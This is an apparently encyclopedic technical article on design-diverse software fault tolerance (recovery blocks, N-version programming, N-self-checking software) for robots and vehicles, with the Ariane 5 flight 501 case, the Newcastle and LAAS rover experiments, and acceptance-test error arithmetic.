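# Recovery blocks, N-version programming and N-self-checking software in autonomous systems

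## Why copies do not protect against design faults

Recovery blocks, N-version programming and N-self-checking software are three methods of keeping a computer system safe despite mistakes in its software. In all three, engineers write two or more different programs for the same job and add a component that decides which output, if any, leaves the system. The N stands for the number of programs. Computer scientists began to develop the methods in the 1970s, and makers of airliners and railway signalling have used them since. Builders of robots and self-driving vehicles face the same problem, with the added difficulty that some of their software is produced by training on data.

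These methods add to the cost of development. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) cites one real system in which the extra cost, from functional specification to system test, was between 42 and 71 per cent. Running copies of one good program on several computers would cost less and works well against broken hardware, but it gives poor protection against mistakes in the program.

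### Fault, error and failure

A warehouse robot that steers by compass might calculate each turn by subtracting its current heading from the desired one. This works until the robot faces 359 degrees and needs to face 1 degree. It should turn 2 degrees clockwise, but the subtraction gives −358, so it turns almost a full circle counterclockwise.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of the error. Here, the fault is the missing line of code that should bring the angle back into range, the error is the number −358 in the robot's memory, and the failure is the swing.

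The distinction matters because a fault does not always lead to an error, or an error to a failure. On most headings the robot's fault is dormant. Even when it becomes active, a new target heading may arrive before the motors respond, so that the program overwrites the −358 and no failure occurs. A failed component is also a fault in the larger system that contains it. For the warehouse, the swinging robot is a fault, and a collision may be the failure.

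A design fault is a mistake in specification, design or code. Unlike a physical fault, such as a burnt-out transistor, it is there from the start and is present in every copy of the program. It often goes undetected because software faults usually depend on the state of the program, and only particular sequences of inputs trigger them (Torres-Pomales, 2000, *Software Fault Tolerance*).

### What a copy can and cannot do

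Suppose three identical computers run the robot's program and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. If each computer independently has a probability *p* of breaking down during a shift, the voter loses its majority only when two or three break down, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For an illustrative *p* of one in ten thousand, this is about three in a hundred million, over 3,000 times lower than the probability that a single computer breaks down.

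Suppose the robot now reaches a heading of 359 degrees. The hardware of all three computers is working, but all three calculate −358, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. If *q* is the probability that this heading occurs during the shift, the three computers together fail with probability *q*, just as one or thirty would. The calculation for hardware assumed that the computers fail independently, but identical programs that receive identical inputs fail together.

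Copies and retries do have some value against one class of software fault. Avižienis and colleagues separate solid faults, which engineers can reproduce at will, from elusive ones, which need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. According to them, most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive. If a program hits one of these, going back to an earlier state and running the same code again will often succeed, because the combination has passed. Copies and retries don't help against solid faults, so Avižienis and colleagues conclude that the channels need separate designs to tolerate those faults.

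### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. An independent inquiry board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement and had a backup. Each of the two units had gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. One was active, and the other ran in parallel so that the main computer could switch to it. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), records that the two units had identical hardware and software.

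That software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It contained a routine for aligning the sensors before launch, which did nothing useful after lift-off. The routine still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came near that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds into the sequence the value exceeded the limit.

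The backup unit failed first. Its computer raised an exception, the signal that an operation cannot be completed, and then shut down, as its specification required. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was by then transmitting a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer processed this as flight data and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The nozzles swung to their limits, the rocket's angle of attack passed 20 degrees, and the aerodynamic load broke it up.

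The developers had identified seven variables whose conversion might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent. They reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a wide margin, which was true for Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the analysis did not cover it. Lions writes that the shutdown rule came from a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Stopping the unit and using the other one is rational if an exception means that a chip has broken, but here the rule shut down two units with working hardware.

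The case is strong evidence that a copy gives no protection against a solid design fault, and the board later reproduced the failure in simulation. It is weaker evidence for writing a second program. A separate team might well have guarded the conversion or chosen a wider integer, but it would have worked from the same specification, which required the processor to shut down on a fault and omitted the trajectory. The board also found that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the problem. It made fourteen recommendations and did not propose a second unit with different software in any of them, though it did want backup policy to take software failures into account. The European Space Agency announced similar repairs in *Ariane 501* (1996). It would turn the alignment routine off after lift-off, keep the processor running when it detects a fault, and test with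 real trajectories.

Better testing may not remove every design fault. Powell and colleagues call defect-free software a laudable aim, but one that developers of a non-trivial system can hardly guarantee with enough confidence when a failure would have extreme human or economic consequences. Flight 501 supports their view to some extent. According to ESA, the tests and reviews of the Ariane 5 programme had led to thousands of corrections, yet this fault remained. For such systems, Powell and colleagues would assume that some design faults remain and design the software to survive them.

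### Variants and the adjudicator

To survive a design fault in its neighbour, a channel needs a different program. Programs designed differently to provide the same service are called variants. One team might write the robot's turning routine by subtracting headings, while another treats the two headings as arrows and calculates the angle between them, which can avoid the jump from 359 to 0. Torres-Pomales states the assumption behind all such schemes, which is that software built differently should fail differently. Experiments are needed to show how far this holds, since two variants can also fail on the same input, which is called a coincident failure.

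Variants need an adjudicator, the component that decides from their outputs what the system delivers. It may be an acceptance test, which checks one output against fixed criteria (for the robot, "reject any turn of more than 180 degrees"), a voter, or a comparator, which checks whether two outputs match. Powell and colleagues point out that the variants' common specification has to state when the adjudicator decides and on which data. Some of the design is therefore always shared. A mistake in the common specification can affect every variant, and a mistake in the adjudicator can make the system fail even when all the variants are correct.

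The three schemes differ mainly in how they handle a wrong output. With recovery blocks, the system restores its earlier state and runs the next variant, called an alternate, until one passes the acceptance test. N-version programming runs all the variants, called versions, and a voter chooses among their outputs, so that the wrong one is outvoted. N-self-checking software detects the error and switches to a spare. It is built from self-checking components, each of which is either a variant with an acceptance test or two variants with a comparator. A component withholds its output when it detects an error.

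Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues published a comparison of the schemes in 1990, and the table follows it.

| Scheme | Order of execution | Type of judgement | Interruption of service after an error | Variants needed to tolerate *f* faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery blocks | One after another | Absolute, by acceptance test | Yes, while the next alternate runs | *f* + 1 |
| N-version programming | In parallel | Relative, by vote | None | *f* + 2 |
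| N-self-checking software with acceptance tests | In parallel | Absolute, by acceptance test | Brief, for the switch | *f* + 1 |
| N-self-checking software with comparators | In parallel | Relative, by comparison | Brief, for the switch | 2(*f* + 1) |

The numbers in the last column depend on how each scheme judges results. With an acceptance test, each fault eliminates one variant, and one good variant must remain. With a comparator, each fault eliminates a pair, because a mismatch does not reveal which of the two is wrong. A voter needs two good versions to outvote the last faulty one, so it takes *f* + 2 versions, provided that faults appear one at a time and the system drops each faulty version before the next one fails. If several versions can give the same wrong answer at once, a majority requires 2*f* + 1. For a single fault, both voting formulas give three.

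All of these numbers are based on the assumption that each fault occurs in only one variant, and they do not account for the quality of the judging. A relative judgement does not require knowing the right answer, but it fails when two variants agree on a wrong one. An absolute judgement can catch a wrong answer even when every variant agrees on it, but only if someone has found a criterion that wrong answers fail to meet.

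The idea of checking one calculation against a different one is older than electronic computers. Powell and colleagues trace it to Dionysius Lardner, who wrote about Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century. Recovery blocks date from a 1975 paper by Brian Randell of Newcastle University. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) retells their history. The abstract of the reprint, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), gives the target as "residual design inadequacies", whereas earlier work had dealt with occasional hardware malfunctions. Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen followed with N-version programming in 1977. The name N-self-checking software came last, in the work of Laprie and colleagues. Academic researchers have studied this technique less than the other two, although Powell and colleagues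 describe it as rather common in systems in service.

### Wrong output and missing output

A system can fail by delivering a wrong output as if it were right. This failure is hazardous if the output can lead to harm, as when the robot's program sends −358 to the motors. If a comparator instead finds that two variants disagree and the robot halts, the system loses its output but has detected the loss and can act on it. Avižienis and colleagues make a related distinction between unsignalled and signalled failures. They add that the detecting mechanism can itself fail, by missing a failure or raising a false alarm.

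On Flight 501, each inertial unit detected its own exception and declared a failure, but detection did not prevent the loss. The active unit kept transmitting, and its diagnostic pattern reached the steering calculation, which led to a wrong command to the nozzles. Stopping its output would probably not have saved the rocket either, since the board considered the mission lost once both units had stopped.

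A system is fail-safe if it can reach a harmless state when it detects a failure. A warehouse robot can stop where it is, and a railway signal can turn red. A rocket or an airliner in flight has no such state within reach, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it can continue the required service after a failure, perhaps in a reduced form. A self-driving car falls between the two, because stopping is harmless in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

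The redundancy a robot needs depends on whether it can stop safely after a fault or must keep moving. Two variants and a comparator are enough for a fail-safe robot, since it can halt when they disagree. To keep moving, it needs a third version, a second pair, or an acceptance test good enough to pick the correct variant. Safety and continuity can also conflict, as Avižienis and colleagues note of safety and availability (readiness for correct service). For example, a delivery robot that halts at every small disagreement between its variants avoids harm but delivers few parcels.

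### When examples stand in for a specification

All of this assumes that somebody can state what a correct output is. For a learned component, whose behaviour developers fit to data, they can do so only partly. Developers of a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images can write down some requirements, such as the distance at which it must detect a person, but they convey the rest through labelled pictures. No document specifies what the network should report for a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a pair of legs behind a van, and the pictures may not make it clear either.

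Conventional software can also be inadequately specified. Avižienis and colleagues describe a kind of specification fault in which a service complies with its specification but still fails, because the specification does not adequately describe the intended function. People may recognise such a failure only by its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one. Inadequate specification is closer to the norm for learned components, and it affects the adjudicator as much as the variants. One line of code can reject a turn of 358 degrees, but no comparably short test can check that an image the network has marked as empty contains no pedestrian.

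## Recovery blocks: try, test and fall back

A recovery block has a fixed order for its alternates and a single acceptance test for all of them. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a memorandum for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, lists steps that amount to the following:

1. Save the state of the program. This saved state is the recovery point.
2. Run the first alternate, known as the primary.
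3. Apply the acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, discard the recovery point and leave the block.
5. If it fails, restore the saved state, run the next alternate and return to step 3.
6. If no alternate is left, the whole block has failed.

In the last case, the block raises an exception so the surrounding program can respond. Xu (1999), in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, lists four ways an alternate can fail: its result may not pass the test, it may run past a time limit, the computer may detect an impossible operation such as division by zero, or another recovery block inside the alternate may have failed. The system treats all four the same way. The list comes from a 1974 paper by Randell's group, published a year before his own.

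### A rejected run

The example below is the warehouse robot's turning routine, in notation that follows Melliar-Smith (1983), *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA. The variable `total` is a running sum of the robot's rotation, which another part of the program uses to correct the robot's gyroscope.

```
ensure   -180 <= turn <= 180
by       turn  := target - heading
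         total := total + turn
else by  turn  := angle from heading arrow to target arrow
         total := total + turn
else error
```

Suppose the robot faces 359 degrees and needs to face 1 degree. Its previous turn was 15 degrees, and its running total is 90.

| Step | `turn` | `total` |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the block and set a recovery point | 15 | 90 |
| Run the primary | −358 | −268 |
| Reject the result and restore the state | 15 | 90 |
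| Run the second alternate | 2 | 92 |
| Accept the result and leave the block | 2 | 92 |

The motors receive the turn only after the block ends, so the robot never starts the long swing. The restoration in the third row is as important as the second routine. Without it, the robot would still turn by the correct 2 degrees, but the total would be −266, and the gyroscope correction would later go wrong for no visible reason.

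The alternates do not have to be equally good, since the same test checks all of them. Developers usually make the best program the primary because it runs every time. For tracking aircraft by radar, Simcox suggests that the primary be a full Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction and continually adjusts their weights. A simpler filter comes second, and the last alternate is dead reckoning, which extends the aircraft's last known course. The standby alternates should not keep their own data between calls, because they do not run when the primary succeeds.

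An older release of the same program can also serve as an alternate. Melliar-Smith credits NASA staff with a proposal to keep a simple, thoroughly validated flight-control program as the fallback while manufacturers improve the primary for a smoother ride or lower fuel consumption. If the new release contains a mistake and the test catches it, the aircraft switches to the old program. He thought this use was more realistic than relying on recovery blocks to make flight control safe. Strict validation would already have removed most faults that affect only one alternate, and the remaining faults would tend to affect the other alternates and the test too.

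He also calculated that a third or fourth alternate adds little, assuming that alternates and tests fail independently. Once there are two, the probability of a wrong output depends mainly on how often the test misses an error, which another alternate does not change.

### What the system has to save

The simplest way to set a recovery point is to copy the whole memory, but Melliar-Smith considered this far too inefficient to do at every block. The program only needs to recover variables that exist outside the block and that an alternate has changed. Nobody can predict which variables these will be, so the system saves each one's old value in a recovery cache just before an alternate first changes it. For the turning block, the cache holds two numbers, 15 and 90, however large the robot's warehouse map is.

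All of this happens automatically, so programmers can write the alternates like any other code and don't need to write restart routines, which could contain mistakes of their own. The acceptance test can also use the old values. In Melliar-Smith's example, the test for a sorting program checks that the items are in order and that their sum hasn't changed.

The extra running time depends on how much an alternate changes and on whether it fails. Xu describes an early version in Pascal, in which sample programs took between 1 and about 11 per cent longer when no error occurred. If the primary failed, restoring the state took up to about 30 per cent of the program's normal running time. The Newcastle group later built a hardware recovery cache for the PDP-11 minicomputer to make this faster.

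Going back to an earlier state is called backward recovery. Its great advantage is that the system does not need to diagnose the error, because it discards everything the alternate did. But this works only if the state was correct on entry and the damage stayed within the part that the system can restore. *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology* (Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues, 1984) describes a procedure with a fault that occasionally produces arbitrary memory addresses. The procedure could overwrite data anywhere in the program, and the error might not be detected until much later. By then, the program may have discarded the recovery point it needs.

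### Blocks inside blocks

An alternate can contain its own recovery blocks. Suppose the robot plans a whole route before it moves, and the route planner, which contains the turning block, is the primary alternate of an outer block. If both turning routines fail, the turning block raises an exception, which the outer block treats as a failure of the planner. The system then restores the state from before the planner started and runs the outer block's second alternate, which might be a program that follows a fixed line on the floor.

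To make this possible, the recovery cache has a separate region for each block in progress. When the turning block succeeds, the planner around it may still fail, so the system moves the old values that the planner might have to restore into the planner's region and discards the rest. After a block has passed its test, the program can undo that block's results only by going back to the start of an enclosing block.

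### The domino effect

So far, the robot has run one program at a time, but in practice it is likely to run several processes at once that exchange messages. If one process goes back to an earlier state, any process that received data it sent after that point has to go back too, because the data may be wrong.

Suppose a robot has a navigation process that saves its state at 0, 4 and 8 seconds, and a scheduling process that saves its state at 0, 2 and 6 seconds. Both keep all their recovery points, and they exchange data at every odd second. At 10 seconds, navigation fails a test and returns to its state at 8 seconds. Scheduling has used the data from second 9, so it returns to second 6. This undoes its part in the exchange at second 7, which navigation's saved state still includes, so navigation has to return to second 4. The exchange at second 5 then forces scheduling back to second 2, and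 the one at second 3 forces navigation back to the start. The one at second 1 does the same to scheduling, so both processes lose all ten seconds of work after a single error.

Randell and Xu call this the domino effect, the danger that a single error makes several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover if their recovery points are not coordinated. Saving the state more often does not necessarily help, because the new recovery points may fall between the wrong messages. The processes need what Simcox calls a recovery line, which is a set of recovery points, one for each process, to which they can all return without any of them keeping data from an exchange that the others have undone.

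One way to find such a line is to let the processes communicate freely, record every exchange, and search the records after an error. This puts no restrictions on the programmers, but Simcox warns that it needs a complex mechanism and that the designer cannot control how much of the system has to go back. Melliar-Smith looked at two ways of keeping the records. Each process can attach a full list of its dependencies to every message, which adds a lot of data but allows quick recovery. Or the processes can work out the dependencies after an error by sending each other requests to go back, which means less overhead in normal operation but much slower recovery.

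Randell's group preferred to plan the recovery line in advance, with a structure they called a conversation. Each process saves its state on entering the conversation. During the conversation, the processes may exchange messages only with each other. They leave together once all have passed their tests. If one fails, they all restore their states and try their next alternates. If the robot's two processes had started a conversation at second 8, the failure at second 10 would have set them back two seconds.

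Conversations can also cause delays, because a process that finishes early has to wait for the slowest member, at least in the simplest form of the scheme. Melliar-Smith praised the idea as elegant and simple but doubted that it was practical, because programmers would have to organise the whole program around the conversations. He also saw an advantage over systems that store messages and resend them after an error, which work only if the alternate uses the same kinds of message as the one that failed. In a conversation, the second set of alternates can exchange entirely different messages, which matters if these alternates come from an older release.

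### Missing a deadline

Retries take time, and a control program may not have any to spare. Suppose the robot must send its motors a command every 50 milliseconds. The primary takes 25 milliseconds, the second alternate takes 20, and each test or restoration takes 2. When the primary succeeds, the command is ready after 27 milliseconds. When it fails, the robot needs 51 milliseconds and misses the deadline, even though the second alternate gives a correct answer.

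A shorter second alternate may solve this. Slivinski and colleagues also mention real-time systems that abandon the calculation for the current cycle and continue with the next one. Xu describes the extreme form, a recovery block with a primary and an empty alternate, which detects the error and ignores the operation that caused it. Skipping a cycle may be harmless for a robot whose motors can hold their last command for another 50 milliseconds, but it only postpones the problem if the same inputs trigger the fault again in the next cycle.

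K. H. Kim and colleagues developed distributed recovery blocks, which avoid the wait by using two computers. Each holds both alternates and the test. The first computer starts with the primary while the second starts with the other alternate. The system uses the first computer's result if it passes the test. If it fails, the second computer's result is already available. In the example, the robot would have a command after 27 milliseconds in either case, plus the time the computers need to signal each other. The computer whose alternate failed still restores its state and runs the other alternate to keep its data consistent with the other computer's.

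This arrangement also protects against the failure of one computer. According to Xu, trials on computer networks indicated that it was feasible for a broad range of real-time applications. He also describes an extended version for nuclear reactor control, which tolerated most of the single and double faults its developers deliberately introduced. The arrangement requires a second computer, so it loses one advantage of ordinary recovery blocks, which can run on a single processor.

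### Actions that cannot be undone

Rolling back restores a program's saved state but cannot undo its physical effects. Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second when a faulty program brakes for an obstacle that is not there. After one second of braking at 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle has slowed to 6 metres per second and moved 8 metres. If the system now restores its state from before the braking, the next alternate will start with a speed that is 4 metres per second too high and a position 8 metres behind the real one.

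Developers can sometimes avoid this by holding the command back until the result has passed its test, as the turning block does. If the error shows only once the vehicle moves, that doesn't help, and the vehicle has to recover forward, meaning that it corrects its present state instead of returning to an old one. If the faulty output went to another computer, Xu notes, a message telling the recipient to disregard it may be enough, but a message can't restore a vehicle's lost speed.

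Slivinski and colleagues consider forward recovery more efficient where it is feasible, but they say the designer needs detailed knowledge of the damage and a strategy for repairing it. They found it hard to imagine such a strategy for unanticipated faults. A robot is somewhat better placed than a program that works only on stored data, because it can measure its speed and position again. It then needs a second program that can continue from wherever the first one left the robot.

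### The Newcastle experiment

Between 1981 and 1984, Tom Anderson led a project at Newcastle University to evaluate recovery blocks in a realistic system. In *Software Fault Tolerance: An Evaluation*, Anderson, Barrett and colleagues (1985) concluded that recovery blocks could significantly improve the reliability of critical real-time systems.

The test system was a naval command and control program, described most fully by Simcox. It received data from simulated radar, sonar and navigation equipment, and an operator used its radar display to direct helicopter attacks on a hostile submarine. The program had about 8,000 lines of code, divided into 14 concurrent activities. To avoid the domino effect, the team used a form of conversation called a dialogue, in which a group of activities chosen in advance shared data only with each other and had a common recovery point. A hardware cache saved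 and restored the state.

Each of the three phases had 60 runs. During a run, an observer tried to trace each detected error to its fault. The run continued until the scenario ended or a failure stopped it. Before the second phase, the team corrected mistakes in the recovery software. For the third, they improved that software further and replaced some alternates with code by inexperienced programmers.

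The main measure was the share of potential failures that the system averted. It was 68 per cent in the first phase, 53 per cent in the second and 81 per cent in the third, or about 67 per cent on average. Excluding failures caused by faults in the recovery mechanism raises the average to 72 per cent. Xu gives a figure of 74 per cent for the whole experiment. The mean time between failures was 0.74 hours with recovery blocks and 0.31 hours without them. The researchers thought both times were too short to be typical, because they had run the simulation in a fast mode during quiet periods.

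The tests and alternates added about 60 per cent to the application software. Simcox also reports 33 per cent more code for the system overheads, 35 per cent more memory and 40 per cent more running time. A later design study for the London Air Traffic Control Centre involved some of the same people. In that study, recovery blocks made the application's outline code about 40 per cent longer, but the study did not examine whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

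The results support the scheme, but the percentages are less precise than they look. The team could not repeat a run exactly, and the share of failures averted dropped in the second phase even though they had just corrected the recovery software. The experiment also covered only one system, and the university that ran it had invented the scheme. Cutting the failure rate by more than half is useful but falls far short of the reliability an aircraft needs. The experiment shows most convincingly that recovery blocks with coordinated recovery points can work in a concurrent program of moderate size.

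### A rover with two planners

Powell and colleagues describe a later experiment at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, which applied the idea to robots that decide for themselves what to do. Such a robot uses a planner, a program that works out a series of actions to reach a set of goals. The planner consists of a search engine and a domain model, which describes the objects in the robot's world, the actions it can take and the constraints on them. If the model is wrong or incomplete, the search engine may find a bad plan or none at all.

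The researchers wrote two domain models for a simulated planetary rover. The rover had to photograph rocks at known positions, communicate with an orbiter during fixed periods and return to its starting point, while avoiding obstacles it did not know about in advance. The first model was mature, and real robots had used it indoors and outdoors. The second was new and deliberately different. For example, the first model gave positions as coordinates, so the rover could move between any two points. The second used named places, such as the start or the site of a photograph, and needed an extra action to return the rover to a named place if a move failed halfway.

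Comparing the two planners' outputs would not have revealed errors, because two valid plans for the same mission can look quite different. The design therefore has four other ways to detect an error:

- A watchdog timer stops a search that takes too long.
- A plan analyser checks a finished plan against a set of constraints before the rover acts on it.
- A plan failure detector notices when an action in the plan fails.
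- A goal checker verifies during execution whether the rover has actually reached its goals.

The prototype contained all of them except the plan analyser, whose design Powell and colleagues call a research topic in its own right. The analyser was the only one of the four that would have worked like the acceptance test in the turning block, checking a complete result before the robot moved.

A small program, the coordinator, manages the two planners. It requests a plan from one and starts the timer. If a plan arrives in time, the rover carries it out, and the coordinator updates the list of goals still within reach. If the timer runs out or the plan fails, the coordinator switches to the other planner. The second planner starts from the rover's present position with the remaining goals, so the rover recovers forward rather than returning to an earlier state. If both planners fail in a row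 from the same state, the coordinator reports that the mission has failed, so that the operator can put the rover into a safe state.

Unlike a recovery block, the coordinator may use a planner again after it has failed. Powell and colleagues allow this because a correct plan can fail when an unexpected obstacle appears, and a faulty planner may still work well in situations that do not trigger its fault. They also assume that the coordinator is simple enough to have no faults.

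To test the design, the researchers used a tool to put faults into the first model by making small changes to it, known as mutations. They then compared a rover that had only this model with one that also had the second. The tests combined four worlds of increasingly difficult obstacles with four increasingly demanding missions. In the hardest combination, the rover had to visit five sites and contact the orbiter four times in an area 12 metres square, with five long, thin obstacles in its way. Small differences in timing could change the outcome, so the researchers ran each of the 16 combinations three times, for a total of 48 runs per fault scenario. Each run took about 20 minutes, so one scenario took about 16 hours.

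Over 28 mutations, the second planner reduced failed missions by 41 per cent in the three simpler worlds and by 29 per cent in all four. The reduction was smaller with the fourth world included, where even a planner without injected faults often could not find a plan. A mission counted as failed if the rover missed even one goal. The proportion of missed photographs, communications and returns also fell.

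These figures show how well the rover detected a bad plan and recovered from it, but they give little evidence about whether two planners would fail together. The researchers injected faults into the first model only, so no mutation could affect both models. If two teams had made the same mistake about the rover's environment, the second planner would have been less help. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions were too few for statistical conclusions about any single combination.

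The rover with two planners and an injected fault still did worse than a rover with one planner and no injected fault. Powell and colleagues attribute this to late detection. The prototype detected a bad plan only when it failed in execution, and by then some goals could be out of reach. For example, if a bad plan puts the rover behind an obstacle while the orbiter passes overhead, the second planner can find a way out, but it cannot make up for the missed communication. Powell and colleagues expect that a plan analyser could improve the results by rejecting such plans before the rover sets off.

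## Acceptance tests and the cost of their mistakes

A good acceptance test can be hard to write, as the rover's missing plan analyser shows. According to Simcox, the inventors of recovery blocks wanted the test to check whether a result is acceptable, not to guarantee that it is correct. The test must still be extremely reliable, so he recommends a short, simple program that is smaller than the programs it checks.

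### Kinds of test

The table shows six checks that suit a vehicle or robot, each with a wrong output that would still pass.

| Check | Example | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The route starts at the robot, ends at the loading bay and crosses no wall on the map | A route through a wall that is missing from the map |
| Reversal | The current heading plus the turn equals the target heading | A turn that goes the long way round |
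| Range and rate | The steering angle stays within 35 degrees and changes by at most 2 degrees per command | A slow drift towards the kerb |
| Physical plausibility | The estimated position is no further from the last one than the robot can travel in that time | A position 1 metre off, on the wrong side of a shelf |
| Another sensor | The speed from the wheels matches the speed from the radar | A speed that is wrong by less than the allowance for sensor noise |
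| Timing | The command arrives within 50 milliseconds | A wrong command that arrives on time |

Combining checks can catch errors that a single check would miss. The warehouse robot's faulty turn of −358 degrees passes the reversal check, because 359 − 358 = 1, but the turning block's range check rejects it. The range check would accept a turn of 20 degrees where 2 is correct, but the reversal check would reject that turn.

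An acceptance test that checks the output against the requirement may still accept a wrong result, because the requirement may be incomplete. *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques* (Smith, 1988) gives the example of a sorting program. Proving that its output is in order does not prove that it contains the same items as the input. Melliar-Smith's test for such a program also checks that the input and output have the same sum, but a program that receives 2 and 3 and returns 1 and 4 would still pass. If the test for a delivery route checks only that the robot reaches each stop on the route on time, a route with no stops passes.

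Torres-Pomales cites an objection to acceptance tests that look for particular mistakes. If designers can list the design faults they expect, they would do better to remove them in a review. Fault tolerance is meant for the faults nobody expected. This favours tests that check whether an output looks like a good one over tests that search for known bad outputs.

### What makes an output easy to check

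Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 are correct takes only one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as an example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. Planning a robot's route is similar. The planner may compare thousands of routes, while the acceptance test only has to follow one across the map and look for collisions.

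Checking that the route is the shortest is much harder, since the test would have to rule out every other route. For some optimisation problems, the program can supply a proof along with its answer. Zhou and colleagues mention dual certificates, numbers that establish a limit no solution can beat. If a planner returns a route of 120 metres and a certificate that no route is shorter, the test only needs to verify the certificate.

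Perception outputs are rarely this easy to check. If a detector reports a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, a test can check whether the laser scanner also measures a roughly human-sized object there. But a report that there is no pedestrian gives the test no particular place to check. To confirm it, the test would have to do the detector's own job and search the whole scene for people, including anyone half hidden by a van.

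Developers can replace the claim that no pedestrian is ahead with a simpler one, for example that the scanner measures free road for the next 40 metres. If the scanner works, a clear reading rules out a pedestrian in that space, and the software does not need to recognise one. However, the test will also reject the output when a plastic bag drifts into that space, so the vehicle will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

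### False accepts and false rejects

A test can make two kinds of mistake. The false-accept rate *b* is the probability that it accepts a wrong output, and the false-reject rate *a* is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Papers on machine learning, such as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), call *b* the false positive rate and 1 − *a* the true positive rate.

Let *p* be the probability that an alternate produces a wrong output on one demand, meaning one run of the block. Assume for now that both alternates have the same *p* and that all mistakes are independent. The first alternate delivers a wrong output with probability *pb*. The test rejects its output with probability

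*r* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*,

where the first term covers the errors it catches and the second covers its false alarms. Only then does the second alternate run, and it delivers a wrong output with probability *pb* as well. The probability that the block delivers a wrong output is therefore

*pb* + *r* × *pb* = *pb*(1 + *r*).

Suppose that *p* is 0.001, *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.001.

| Outcome | Formula | Probability |
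|---|---|---|
| First alternate delivers a correct output | (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) | 0.998001 |
| First alternate delivers a wrong output | *pb* | 0.0001 |
| Second alternate delivers a correct output | *r*(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) | 0.001895 |
| Second alternate delivers a wrong output | *r* × *pb* | 0.0000002 |
| Block delivers nothing | *r*² | 0.0000036 |

The block delivers a wrong output about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in 1,000 for a single program without a test. About 99.8 per cent of the block's wrong outputs come from the first alternate. A perfect second alternate would hardly change the total, because it would never run when the test accepts the first one's mistake, so the total can't fall below *pb*. Halving *b* would halve the total. To reach one wrong output in a billion with these alternates, the test could miss only one error in a million.

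The second alternate mainly provides continuity. It reduces the number of demands on which the block delivers nothing from about 1,900 per million to fewer than 4 per million.

### When the test shares the mistake

The value of *b* depends on which mistakes the primary makes as well as on the test, although the calculation treats it as a property of the test alone. Suppose the warehouse map gives directions anticlockwise from north, while the robot's compass measures them clockwise. The programmers of the primary and of the test both assume that everything is clockwise. The robot faces north and has to turn west, which the map records as 90 degrees. The primary orders a turn of 90 degrees clockwise, which would leave the robot facing east. The test, working exactly as its programmer intended, adds 90 to the heading of 0, gets the target of 90 and accepts the turn. If the second alternate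 had read the map correctly and ordered a turn of −90 degrees, the test would have rejected it.

Let *s* be the share of the primary's errors that come from a misunderstanding also built into the test. The test accepts all of these errors and a fraction *b* of the rest, so its false-accept rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*. If *b* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2, this rate is 0.28, and the block delivers nearly three times as many wrong outputs as it would if *s* were 0. If *s* is 1, the test accepts all of the primary's errors and does not reduce the number of wrong outputs.

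Arlat and colleagues (1990), in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, model a recovery block with two alternates. They assume that the test catches any error caused by a fault in the primary alone, so they attribute every error it misses after the primary runs to a fault that the primary and the test share. Such a fault leads directly to what they call a catastrophic failure, the delivery of a wrong result. A fault that the two alternates share, but the test does not, leads to a benign failure, in which the test rejects both results and the block delivers no result. For safety, keeping the test independent of the primary matters more than keeping the alternates independent of each other.

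Torres-Pomales describes using fault trees, diagrams that trace a possible failure back to its causes, to decide what an acceptance test should check. If designers stop near the top of the tree, their tests depend on the requirements and stay fairly independent of the program. Tests based on lower levels are easier to write, but they depend on details of the design they are supposed to check. Even tests from the top of the tree inherit any mistake in the requirements.

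### Missed errors and needless interventions

Designers can usually make a test stricter, for instance by reducing the permitted difference between wheel speed and radar speed. The test then misses fewer errors but rejects more correct outputs.

Even with a false-reject rate of one in a thousand, 53 per cent of the rejected outputs in the example above were correct, because correct outputs are far more common than wrong ones. A robot that sends a command every 50 milliseconds sends 576,000 in an eight-hour shift, so the test would reject about 575 correct commands. This may be acceptable if each rejection only starts the second alternate, but if each one triggers an emergency stop, the robot stops more than once a minute. For a vehicle on a motorway, a needless stop is also dangerous.

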